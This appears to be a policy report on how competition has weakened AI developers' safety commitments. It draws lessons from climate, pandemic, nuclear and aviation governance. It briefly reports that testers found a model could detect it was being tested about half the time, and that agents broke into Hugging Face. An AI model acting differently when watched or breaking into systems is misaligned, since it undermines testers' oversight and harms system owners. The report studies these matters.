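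Anthropic's clause has changed more. The company published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and promised not to train or release a model capable of causing a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund found that a footnote in that version already contained an exception, and it grew with each major revision.

| Framework | What a rival would have to do | What the company could then do |
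|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Act so recklessly that a global catastrophe was probably imminent | Loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its own safeguards, while urging the US government to act |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Release a model with High or Critical abilities without comparable safeguards | Adjust its safeguards under the three conditions above |
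| Anthropic, February 2026 | Nothing | Keep its existing safeguards, and add the strongest ones only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have them too |

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced a high safety standard that it could lower if rivals were careless with a lower one that it will raise if rivals are careful. It also dropped its promise to pause development. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that made these changes attributes them to "a collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

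An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. Firstpost reports that the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. This is the clearest case on record of competition weakening an AI norm, and it happened because of what Anthropic expected its rivals to do.

Anthropic also had other reasons for rewriting its policy. Under the old policy, finding that a model had crossed a threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so the company had an incentive not to make that finding. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also argued that security good enough to stop the most capable governments from stealing a model is not yet possible. But competition underlies both problems, because a company with no rivals could admit that a model had crossed a threshold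 and wait until it had built the safeguards.

Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and thought it better for the company to be honest than to leave in place a promise it would not keep. They also warned that other companies might use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return. In return for its change, Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports that cover some unreleased models, and a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. It also kept its existing protections.

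Several other revisions had no obvious connection to rivals. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between its full evaluations from three months to six, because frequent testing left its teams no time to improve the tests. In May 2025 it stopped requiring one of its security standards to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as a well-placed employee working for a foreign government. Eight days later it first applied that standard to a model. Anthropic explained that the dangers in question did not depend on anyone stealing the model, but the timing suggests that the company was also fitting the standard to the security it could achieve.

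### Who can tell whether a line has been crossed?

A third kind of change is to the thresholds themselves. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, sets a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic will treat it as crossed if progress reaches about twice the fastest rate sustained without much help from AI, automation is a plausible cause, and further acceleration looks likely. The July revision added that steady overall progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI.

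On 5 November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Four METR researchers had spent 11 weeks inside the company. METR's measure is narrower than Anthropic's, so the finding does not prove that the company has crossed its own threshold, but it is close enough that Anthropic should respond.

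Competition has also weakened openness, even where it left safeguards alone, and this makes it harder for outsiders to check AI companies' claims. *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, and that its co-founder Sam McCandlish said publishing it could have helped competitors speed up their own research. Evaluators such as METR still get only the access each company allows. Anthropic and then OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside the company with nearly the same access as employees, but the blogger thezvi wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither had fully kept the promise, because both had intellectual property to hide.

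### The first model at the highest level

OpenAI's April 2025 framework contained a rule much like the one Anthropic dropped. If a model reached the Critical level in hacking, the company would "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. A model would reach it if, for example, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

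The rule was first tested on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI concluded that a model called Astra might have reached the Critical level, shortly after its agents broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped one type of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release, put its largest planned training run on hold, and allowed work on Astra only in more isolated computer systems. The extra monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it covered.

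The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails* reports that OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Four days later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was the company's first at the Critical level and described the safeguards it would use.

OpenAI therefore slowed down, at some loss to itself, and its August statement did not use the clause about careless rivals. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the company was still rewriting its framework on 18 August, although in 2025 it had expected to finish that update before any model became so capable. OpenAI also judged for itself when the safeguards were good enough. Rodriguez's *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* reports that outside testers found Astra could detect about half the time that it was in a test, and told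 OpenAI they could not say whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. A rule that requires a company to stop but lets it decide when to resume can stay in force under competition without restraining the company very much.

In November, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had also held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to give itself more time to meet its safety standards.

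### Companies that gave something up

Several companies have accepted a disadvantage that the simplest race models would not predict. On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, no particular incident prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks substantial, since American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

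Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* doubts that the delay means much, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training start. Anthropic had already told investors in a filing on 26 October, before its shares went on sale, that it had put off a training run by more than a month. The article accepts that the schedule did change, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk, but notes that the company went on releasing products on time. Its share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is hard to interpret, but investors do not seem to have thought the delay expensive. Still, Anthropic chose to delay training while facing strong rivals.

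On the same day, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise each limit only when they can show adequate safeguards. The proposal would bind rivals too, so it does not show that OpenAI would keep such a limit alone. The people who build the models seem to think that would be hard. In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, printed in full in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that describes each company and country as "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

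The Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model, released in October 2026. It chose to limit what its model could do even though it was behind the American leaders. Moonshot publishes its models for anyone to download and cannot monitor their use afterwards, so precautions during training matter more for it than for a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

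Restraint, like loosening, can have mixed causes. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models for some weeks (Ramzanali and Lenhart 2026, *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*). A developer that has seen this may slow down partly to keep the government from doing it again. Amodei also describes a commercial reward for caution. He has asked people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then take more interest in the practice.

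### New state laws

While companies loosened their promises, American states turned parts of them into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act. Williams and Freund point out that both laws, and the EU's rules on frontier models, built on the voluntary frameworks. Illinois will soon require independent audits.

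California's law lets a company weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. thezvi complains that Anthropic wrote one document to satisfy the law and kept its real policy in another.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. After heavy industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it that December only with changes that brought it close to California's weaker law and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

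Those seeking to override the state laws have openly cited competition with China as a reason. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a plan to block states from regulating AI. The idea has since come back, and a draft federal bill that Anthropic privately gave to lawmakers in 2026 would have replaced state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reports. After the draft leaked, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of it, and Amodei wrote that any federal law should mainly set minimum standards that states could exceed.

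### Where other standards fell and where they rose

Economists and political scientists have looked for races to the bottom in other fields for decades, and have found them in some. The plainest example is corporate tax. The average rate across the countries that the OECD tracks fell from about 28 per cent in 2000 to about 21 per cent in the early 2020s. Michael Devereux, Ben Lockwood and Michela Redoano studied 21 rich countries from 1982 to 1999 and found that when other countries cut their rates by one percentage point, a typical country cut its own by about 0.7 points, but only among countries that let capital move freely. Revenue from the tax held up much better than the rates, partly because governments allowed fewer deductions.

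Labour standards fell in a less visible way. Ronald Davies and Krishna Chaitanya Vadlamannati examined 135 countries between 1985 and 2002 and found that when standards fell in some countries, others tended to follow. The effect was stronger for the enforcement of labour laws than for the laws themselves. OpenAI's shorter tests look similar, since the company cut testing time without changing a written rule.

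Environmental rules have mostly not followed the pattern. David Wheeler reported in 2001 that air pollution had fallen in the big cities of China, Mexico and Brazil, the three developing countries that attracted the most foreign investment. A race to the bottom should have made it worse. Pollution rules add little to most firms' costs, so firms rarely move to avoid them.

Sometimes a strict government with a large market leads others to raise their standards. The political scientist David Vogel called this the California effect, after the state's limits on car exhaust. Federal law let California set stricter limits than the rest of the country, and car makers had to meet them to sell there. In 1990 Congress raised the national standards to California's level and allowed the state to set stricter ones again. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, described the same effect for the EU and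 called it the Brussels effect. It happens when the market is too large to abandon and making one version of a product for everyone is cheaper than making two.

Privacy law shows how much that last condition matters. When the EU's data protection rules took effect in 2018, Microsoft extended the main rights in them to its customers everywhere. Facebook instead changed its terms so that the European rules would not cover about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America.

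Frontier AI resembles cars in that a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere, so it cannot easily secure the model's weights in California and neglect them elsewhere. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published a single framework to show how it meets both California's law and the EU's code of practice, which is some sign of this influence. But a company can still offer a weaker filter, or an earlier release, in a country that does not object. New York's experience also suggests that the largest market can lead a stricter neighbour to loosen its rules to match, as well as lead a laxer one to tighten them.

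### Which norms gave way

Competition has most weakened companies' promises to stop development in the future regardless of what rivals did. A company that keeps such a promise could fall behind rivals that are not bound by it. Companies have also become less open about their research, because rivals can use what they reveal. Norms have lasted better where following them takes little time, where a company had already paid for the safeguards, or where a law put the same burden on its competitors. Developers tightened security against their own models after the Hugging Face break-in, since a developer suffers directly when its agents attack other people's computers.

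The known pauses have also been short. OpenAI held up its largest training run for about three weeks, and Anthropic delayed its next one by at least six. Anthropic also held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, which Amodei said probably lost it "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That delay, the longest of the three, lasted about four months, but a hard safety problem might take years to solve. Companies appear willing to give up part of a lead for safety. No leading developer has yet had to choose between breaking a promise to stop and letting a less careful rival overtake it, and Anthropic rewrote its policy to avoid that choice.

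## How far AI resembles climate change and pandemics

AI companies have voluntarily slowed down for weeks or a few months. People who want longer slowdowns have borrowed mechanisms from other fields. National pledges are designed for greenhouse gases, trade limits worked for the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, and quick warnings help with disease outbreaks. Whether any of these mechanisms would work for frontier AI depends on which of these problems it resembles, and in what respects.

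### Three ways that efforts combine

A global public good is a benefit that every country enjoys whether or not it helped to provide it, such as a stable climate. Barrett, the economist who modelled treaties without penalties, sorted such goods by how countries' efforts combine, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006):

- A summation good depends on everyone's total effort. Cuts in greenhouse gases and ozone-depleting chemicals are of this kind.
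- A weakest-link good depends on the country that does least. While smallpox survived in one country, all the others had to keep guarding against it.
- A best-shot good depends on the country that does most. American researchers developed the polio vaccines for Americans, and the rest of the world then used them.

Free riding is worst with summation goods, which depend on countries' combined effort, and polluting industries may also move to the countries that do least. With a weakest-link good, where the smallest effort determines the result, a country that does nothing often spoils the result for itself as well. Eradicating smallpox cost about $100 million more than controlling it and saved the world about $1.35 billion a year. Even so, eradication nearly failed because some poor countries could not afford their part and rich ones gave little beyond their compulsory contributions, so the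 main need was for help rather than punishment.

Outbreak control is mostly a weakest-link good, since a disease that one country fails to contain can reach the rest. But other countries can partly protect themselves with border checks and vaccines, and developing a vaccine is a best-shot effort.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply all three kinds of public good to AI in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. Common safety tests need broad participation, or developers will move to countries with laxer rules. Basic monitoring is a weakest-link problem, because an unsafe system built in one country can endanger every country. A breakthrough in making systems reliable is a best-shot good, because one laboratory could make it and everyone could use it.

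The risk of a catastrophe from AI lies somewhere between the summation and weakest-link kinds. Suppose three developers have independent chances of 1, 1 and 20 per cent of causing one. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.8, or 21.6 per cent. If the two careful developers removed all their own risk, the total would fall only to 20 per cent. If the careless one halved its risk, the total would fall to 11.8 per cent. The total therefore depends on everyone's effort when developers are about equally careful, but almost entirely on the least careful developer when it is much more careless than the rest.

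A best-shot discovery would lower the total only if the careless developer used it. Blomquist and colleagues point out that safety research often makes models more capable, so a government may not want to share it with a rival. They think monitoring tools, testing methods and shutdown mechanisms are easier to separate from capabilities than research on aligning models with human intentions.

Any country can be the weakest link in controlling disease, because an outbreak can start anywhere, but only a few countries have developers that could build a dangerous frontier model. An agreement on AI therefore doesn't need 190 members to be effective at first, though it does need the careless countries. A limit on development also resembles what Barrett's *Why cooperate?* calls "mutual restraint", in which states agree on what not to do.

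### The four problems side by side

| | Ozone | Greenhouse gases | Outbreaks | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind of good | Summation | Summation | Mostly weakest link | Mixed |
| Who a breach hurts | Everyone, over decades | Everyone, over decades or longer | The country of origin, then others within weeks | Anyone from a single user to all of humanity |
| What a state gains by breaking ranks | Cheaper chemicals | Cheaper energy | Some weeks of normal trade | Possibly a lasting economic and military lead |
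| Substitute | Yes, for most uses | Yes for electricity, less so for steel, cement and flying | None | None for the most capable models |
| Who must agree | A few producers first, then everyone | About twenty large emitters | Nearly every country | Two countries and a handful of companies, for now |
| Who holds the facts | Chemical makers and scientists who sample the air | Mostly governments | Hospitals, laboratories and health ministries | Companies |
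| Speed of change | Decades | Decades | Days | Months |
| Can outsiders see a breach? | Yes, sometimes after years | Roughly | Usually, though its cause may stay hidden | Large data centres, but not what they are computing |

The harm from breaking a global norm varies far more for AI than for climate change or pandemics. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes harms ranging from local incidents, such as a self-driving car crash, through catastrophes that affect about a tenth of the world's population, to disasters from which humanity would never recover. National law can handle most local incidents, as it does with faulty cars. The case for an international agreement rests on the most severe harms, because there may be no chance to correct a weak treaty after they occur.

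The gain from breaking an AI agreement is also larger. A Chinese foam maker that used CFC-11 saved some money, whereas a government that secretly continued frontier development during a pause might expect to dominate its rivals. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, offers some reassurance about the case where the leader stops and the follower does not. In the model, the follower is six months behind and gets 81 per cent of its initial speed from the leader's ideas. Once the leader stops, those ideas run out as the gap closes, and the follower needs twelve months to catch up. Gan chose these numbers for illustration rather than measuring them, but ChinaTalk's claim that Chinese labs are drafting behind American ones relies on the same mechanism.

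Ozone depletion was unusually easy to address because manufacturers could replace CFCs without giving up refrigerators. The American chemical company DuPont, the largest producer, announced in 1988 that it would phase out CFCs. Frontier AI has no such replacement. Narrow systems could do some of the work, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, but governments and companies want the general abilities. The closest substitute would be a safer way of building equally capable models. If safety research makes models more reliable, and so more useful, companies might adopt it without being forced to.

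AI's main advantage is that an agreement could start with only the United States and China. Barrett's example of an easy agreement is the one between the United States and Canada to clean up the Great Lakes. If one country cheats, the other can credibly threaten to pollute again, because doing so hurts only those two countries. The threat weakens as more countries join, as it does among many companies. But a two-country agreement would end if either country left, whereas the Paris Agreement continued after the United States withdrew.

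Companies hold the information about their AI systems, which makes agreements between governments harder to keep. A government can estimate its country's carbon emissions from fuel sales and customs records, but it has no similar records of how an AI system behaved in a company's tests. It also cannot report an incident it hasn't been told about.

The climate and ozone agreements became easier to sustain over time because substitutes became cheaper, whereas an AI pause becomes harder to sustain in Gan's model. Companies keep adding chips for other uses, doubling computing power every six months, so a country that cheats later can catch up faster. The follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to 5.74 months after two years. Cooperation fails after 18.9 months, when the catch-up time drops below about 6.9 months and the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the pause is worth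 to the countries. Cooperation lasts 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much, and is not worth starting if it costs twice as much. The five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project would need much cheaper monitoring or other help, such as verified safety research on both sides.

### What outsiders can measure

Governments calculate most carbon dioxide emissions from the amount of coal, oil and gas their countries burn, since each tonne of a given fuel releases a nearly fixed amount of gas. False or careless fuel statistics can therefore hide a good deal of emissions. In 2015 China revised its past coal use upwards, by as much as 17 per cent for some years. Air samples show the world total very precisely, and satellites can detect large methane leaks and emissions from some power stations, but assigning the total to countries is harder. A state could hide a small breach of its target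 for a while, but it could hardly hide a large one for decades.

Pathogens are detectable because they make people ill. A laboratory can identify a virus from its genome within hours, and small differences between samples help show when and where it began to spread. Proving who was at fault is harder. In 1979 an accident at a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the military's responsibility in 1992, and two years later scientists showed that the victims had been downwind of the laboratory.

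For AI, outsiders can measure buildings, electricity and chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, judge that satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, mainly because of their cooling equipment. Ten megawatts is enough to power 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. In one researcher's test, a program that searched satellite images found every site above that size and missed all four below it. A hundred chips fit in a shipping container and need no unusual cooling. Researchers have also used sales records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million to remain unaccounted for after further work.

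Whether this is good enough depends on the limit. Four of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would ban training runs above a fixed number of calculations, and their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷. If an H100 manages about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second in practice, a hidden site would need this long to reach each limit:

| Limit on training | 1,000 chips | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
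|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ calculations | 29 days | 3 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ calculations | 9.5 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 10²⁷ calculations | 79 years | 8 years | 9.5 months |

A violator could break the two lower limits using a site too small for satellites to find. Breaking the highest limit in under a year would require hiding about 100,000 chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten call difficult but cannot rule out. As algorithms improve, that limit also has to fall, to a level that could be broken at a site satellites would miss.

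Finding a data centre also doesn't show what it is doing. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose that states declare their large computing clusters and how they use them, and that others check the declarations. They describe six layers of checks:

1. Security features built into AI chips keep a record of the work that the chips do.
2. Devices attached to the network copy the data passing between chips, and inspectors compare it with the declared work.
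3. Sensors measure signs such as power use, and trusted computers rerun parts of the declared work, to check that it accounts for everything the chips could have done.
4. Whistleblower programmes protect and reward employees who report violations.
5. Inspectors interview employees and look for inconsistencies.
6. Intelligence agencies collect information of their own.

The layers are largely independent, and any one of them, if complete, could in principle catch a violation that the others missed. Secure computers would run the agreed tests and release only the result, such as a pass or a fail, so inspectors would not need to see the models themselves. This answers part of China's objection to opening its models to foreigners.

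Baker and colleagues acknowledge that a determined state could probably get round the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The three layers that rely on people could start soon, but they would work only if somebody who knew about the cheating was willing to reveal it or could not lie convincingly. All six cover activities that use thousands of chips for months, so a small group running a stolen model could escape notice. The proposal also leaves open which rules would prevent harm and how to respond to a state that breaks them. Because cheating will get easier as chips and algorithms improve, Baker and colleagues see verification as a way to understand each new ability and prepare defences before it spreads, rather than to block it for ever.

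Building the technology has barely begun. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), for example, gives a schematic design for the second layer and does not cover hidden data centres.

### The nuclear comparison

Nuclear arms control is the usual model for verification between rivals. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes how inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. It argues that AI has no comparable measurement that would reveal a harmful outcome before it happens.

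*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds closer parallels in the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. A register of chips would resemble the agency's accounts of nuclear material, and monitoring electricity would resemble testing the environment for traces of that material. Both parallels have serious limits. Chips are not radioactive, and a model's weights, unlike uranium, can be copied and posted online.

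Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Hatz found that many uses of the comparison hold up, though critics often say the two fields are too different because private companies lead in AI, the software has countless peaceful uses, and no event like Hiroshima has produced a shared view of the danger. Nuclear strategy gives researchers precise terms for rivalry and deterrence. Researchers can also learn from failures, such as the American plan of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as a way of preserving American dominance. Because statesmen once took such a plan seriously, bold proposals for AI are easier to discuss.

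Hatz collected cautions about the quality of the evidence. Nuclear history happened once, so nobody can tell which outcomes were luck. The surviving record may also be biased, and it is easy to claim too much from it.

Another danger, given the variety of the works, is choosing a comparison to suit the conclusion. Advocates of an American sprint towards powerful AI cite the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, while advocates of inspection cite the International Atomic Energy Agency. The same happens with climate and disease. Someone who wants a near-universal treaty can point to the Paris Agreement, and someone who wants trade penalties can point to the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. A fairer test is to ask why a mechanism worked in its own field and whether the same conditions hold for AI.

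### Which mechanisms would carry over

Rapid notification is likely to transfer to AI. Rivals that distrust each other still want early warning of a runaway AI system or a new method of attack, as they do of an outbreak. A right like the World Health Organization's to act on news reports and doctors' messages should transfer too, since it would reduce reliance on companies and governments to report on themselves. Both would first need national laws requiring companies to report to their own governments.

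Shared scientific assessment is also likely to transfer to AI, and the UN's AI panel has already begun this work. Joint research on verification looks promising too. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) identifies verification methods and shared protocols as areas that may suit cooperation between rivals. The Montreal Protocol's procedure for tightening existing rules without a new treaty would be even more useful for AI than it was for ozone, because AI changes faster. States would probably accept such a procedure for testing standards, but not for limits on what they may build.

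The Paris Agreement's system of pledge and review is a doubtful model for AI. It adds up national efforts, but much of the danger from AI may come from one careless developer, whom a good overall result would hide. AI also has no unit of measurement like the tonne of carbon. The Paris reporting cycle could still be useful if each government had to publish the results for its least careful frontier developer rather than a national total.

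Trade limits on countries outside an AI agreement are also of doubtful use. Members could cut off chips more easily than members of the Montreal Protocol could have cut off CFCs. But countries could replace CFCs, while an AI agreement might require them to give up a chance of strategic dominance. Trade limits would therefore work better for enforcing a modest duty, such as outside testing, than a long pause.

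There is no support yet for exchanging AI incident data for a share of the benefits, as pandemic negotiators are trying to do with virus samples and vaccines. Poorer countries often hold the virus samples that richer ones need, which gives them something to bargain with. In AI, the same few companies hold both the incident data and the products, and they are more likely to want protection from lawsuits and competitors in return for sharing the data.

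There is no evidence that scientists could detect a breach of an AI limit from a distance, as they detected the CFC-11 emissions. Checking a ban on a dangerous ability would depend on access to the computers inside a data centre. Without that access, each side would have to rely mainly on spies and whistleblowers to know whether the other was keeping to a limit. A limit that each side trusts the other to keep is the only mechanism borrowed from climate and pandemic agreements that could slow AI development.

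## What made incident reporting work in other industries

Airlines, nuclear operators and software companies have spent decades working out how to get people to report that something went wrong, ideally before anyone is hurt. Many of the lessons come from near misses, events that could have caused harm but did not, because they are so common. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) cites a hospital study in which 82 per cent of reported incidents did no harm and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm.

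People have good reason to keep quiet about a near miss. A pilot who descends too early and narrowly clears a mountain has broken a rule, possibly without anyone else noticing, and risks a fine or a suspended licence by reporting it. American aviation dealt with this fear in the 1970s, after a crash that could have been prevented if the crew had known about another crew's near miss.

### The reports that pilots send to NASA

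On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in cloud, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), United told its own pilots, but there was no system for telling pilots at other airlines.

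The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme within five months. It then decided that pilots would say more to an organisation that could not punish them, and it pays NASA, the space agency, to run the programme. The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in April 1976. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how it handles a report:

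1. A pilot, controller, mechanic, flight attendant or anyone else sends in an account of what happened. The sender's name is on a strip at the top of the form.
2. Two analysts, who are themselves experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days.
3. If the hazard needs attention, NASA sends an alert without names to whoever can fix it, such as an airport or the FAA.
4. An analyst may telephone the sender with questions. NASA then returns the strip as a receipt, removes identifying details and destroys the original.
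5. NASA puts selected reports in a public database and prints extracts in a monthly newsletter.

The FAA promises not to punish anyone on the basis of the reports pilots send to NASA. If it learns of the same mistake from another source, it can still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence, provided the pilot reported to NASA within ten days. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) also requires that the mistake was inadvertent, such as straying into the wrong airspace, and that the pilot had no violation in the previous five years. The policy does not cover accidents, a lack of competence or crimes such as flying drunk. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached.

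NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and now usually receives more than 10,000. By April 2026 the total had passed 2.3 million, and NASA had issued more than 8,150 alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. NASA cannot require anyone to act on its alerts, but in 2023, after an alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport agreed to enlarge a painted cross and move it closer to the runway edge.

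A similar system failed on the railways. The Federal Railroad Administration also hired NASA to run confidential reporting, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies joined, and some of those left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim attribute the difference to industry support, which the FAA had won by involving airlines and unions early. Railway workers are also protected only if their company has signed up, whereas pilots can report to NASA without their airline's agreement.

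### Investigations that do not assign blame

Air crash investigators need the truth from people who may lose their jobs or be jailed for telling it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, maintains the international rules for investigations in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. ICAO's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13* explains that the country where the crash happened leads the investigation. The countries that registered, operated, designed and built the aircraft may each send a representative, and a country that lost many citizens may send an expert. The investigators must issue a preliminary report within 30 days and should try to publish a final one within 12 months.

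The only purpose of an air accident investigation is to prevent another accident. Under ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), any proceedings about blame or liability must be separate. A manufacturer can therefore lend its engineers to the investigators without formally joining a trial, and the findings can reach every airline that flies the same model. The drawback for bereaved families is that the investigation explains the crash without determining who is responsible.

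The rules work badly when the country leading the investigation caused the crash. In January 2020 Iranian forces shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing 176 people. Iran denied responsibility for three days, then led the investigation and took six months to have the flight recorders read in France. ATC News' *ICAO strengthens global framework for accident investigations, addresses conflicts of interest* reports that ICAO is updating Annex 13 because recent crashes with suspected unlawful interference raised similar doubts about the independence of investigations.

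### What Boeing knew about the 737 MAX

All these arrangements were in place when two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months and killed 346 people. The new model had larger engines that made it less stable in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on one of the plane's two sensors that measure the angle between the wing and the airflow. Boeing did not mention MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

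*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing had also withheld a test result. When MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, which the pilot considered "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Boeing had no legal duty to give the FAA this result. In 2016, a Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to check designs on its behalf raised concerns about MCAS inside the company but did not pass them to the agency.

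Openness would have been expensive for Boeing. AirInsight quotes the committee's finding that the company had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per plane if the FAA required simulator training for the new model.

Information also got lost inside an airline. On 28 October 2018 a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight to Jakarta, and an off-duty pilot in the spare seat helped the crew regain control by cutting power to the part of the tail that MCAS was moving. The captain recorded three warnings in the maintenance log but left out the nose-down movements and the switches the crew had used to stop them. The next morning a different crew took off in the same plane, met the same fault and crashed into the Java Sea. FlightGlobal reports that Indonesian investigators blamed the incomplete entry on the captain's poor understanding of how the faults were connected.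 Boeing had not told pilots that MCAS existed, so the captain could hardly have reported that it had malfunctioned.

NASA's system seems to have contained no warning either. After the second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, Fortune (2019) reported that two American crews had described the nose of a 737 MAX suddenly dropping. MCAS seems not to have caused these drops, because both began just after the pilots switched on the autopilot. MCAS works only when the autopilot is off, as an American Airlines pilot points out in Talking Points Memo's *Pilots Have Reported Issues In US With New Boeing Jet*.

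After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA knew about MCAS, and its analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency told pilots how to respond and let the planes fly while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded them three days after the second crash, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

In December 2020 Congress required manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information about their designs to the FAA. The Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the government, and a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 after the company agreed to pay or invest another $1.1 billion (PBS, 2025). A promise of confidentiality helps a pilot who wants to report a mistake, but it would not have removed the commercial reason Boeing's managers had to say nothing.

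According to the FAA, an airline or manufacturer that promptly discloses a violation and agrees to fix it gets a letter of correction instead of a fine. This works for violations that a company wants to resolve, but it does much less to encourage disclosure of information that could change the cost of selling a product.

### Nuclear power after Chernobyl

The nuclear industry also had a near miss that other operators weren't warned about. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling. They found the valve in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor urged it to warn its other customers, but it didn't. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the reactor core melted.

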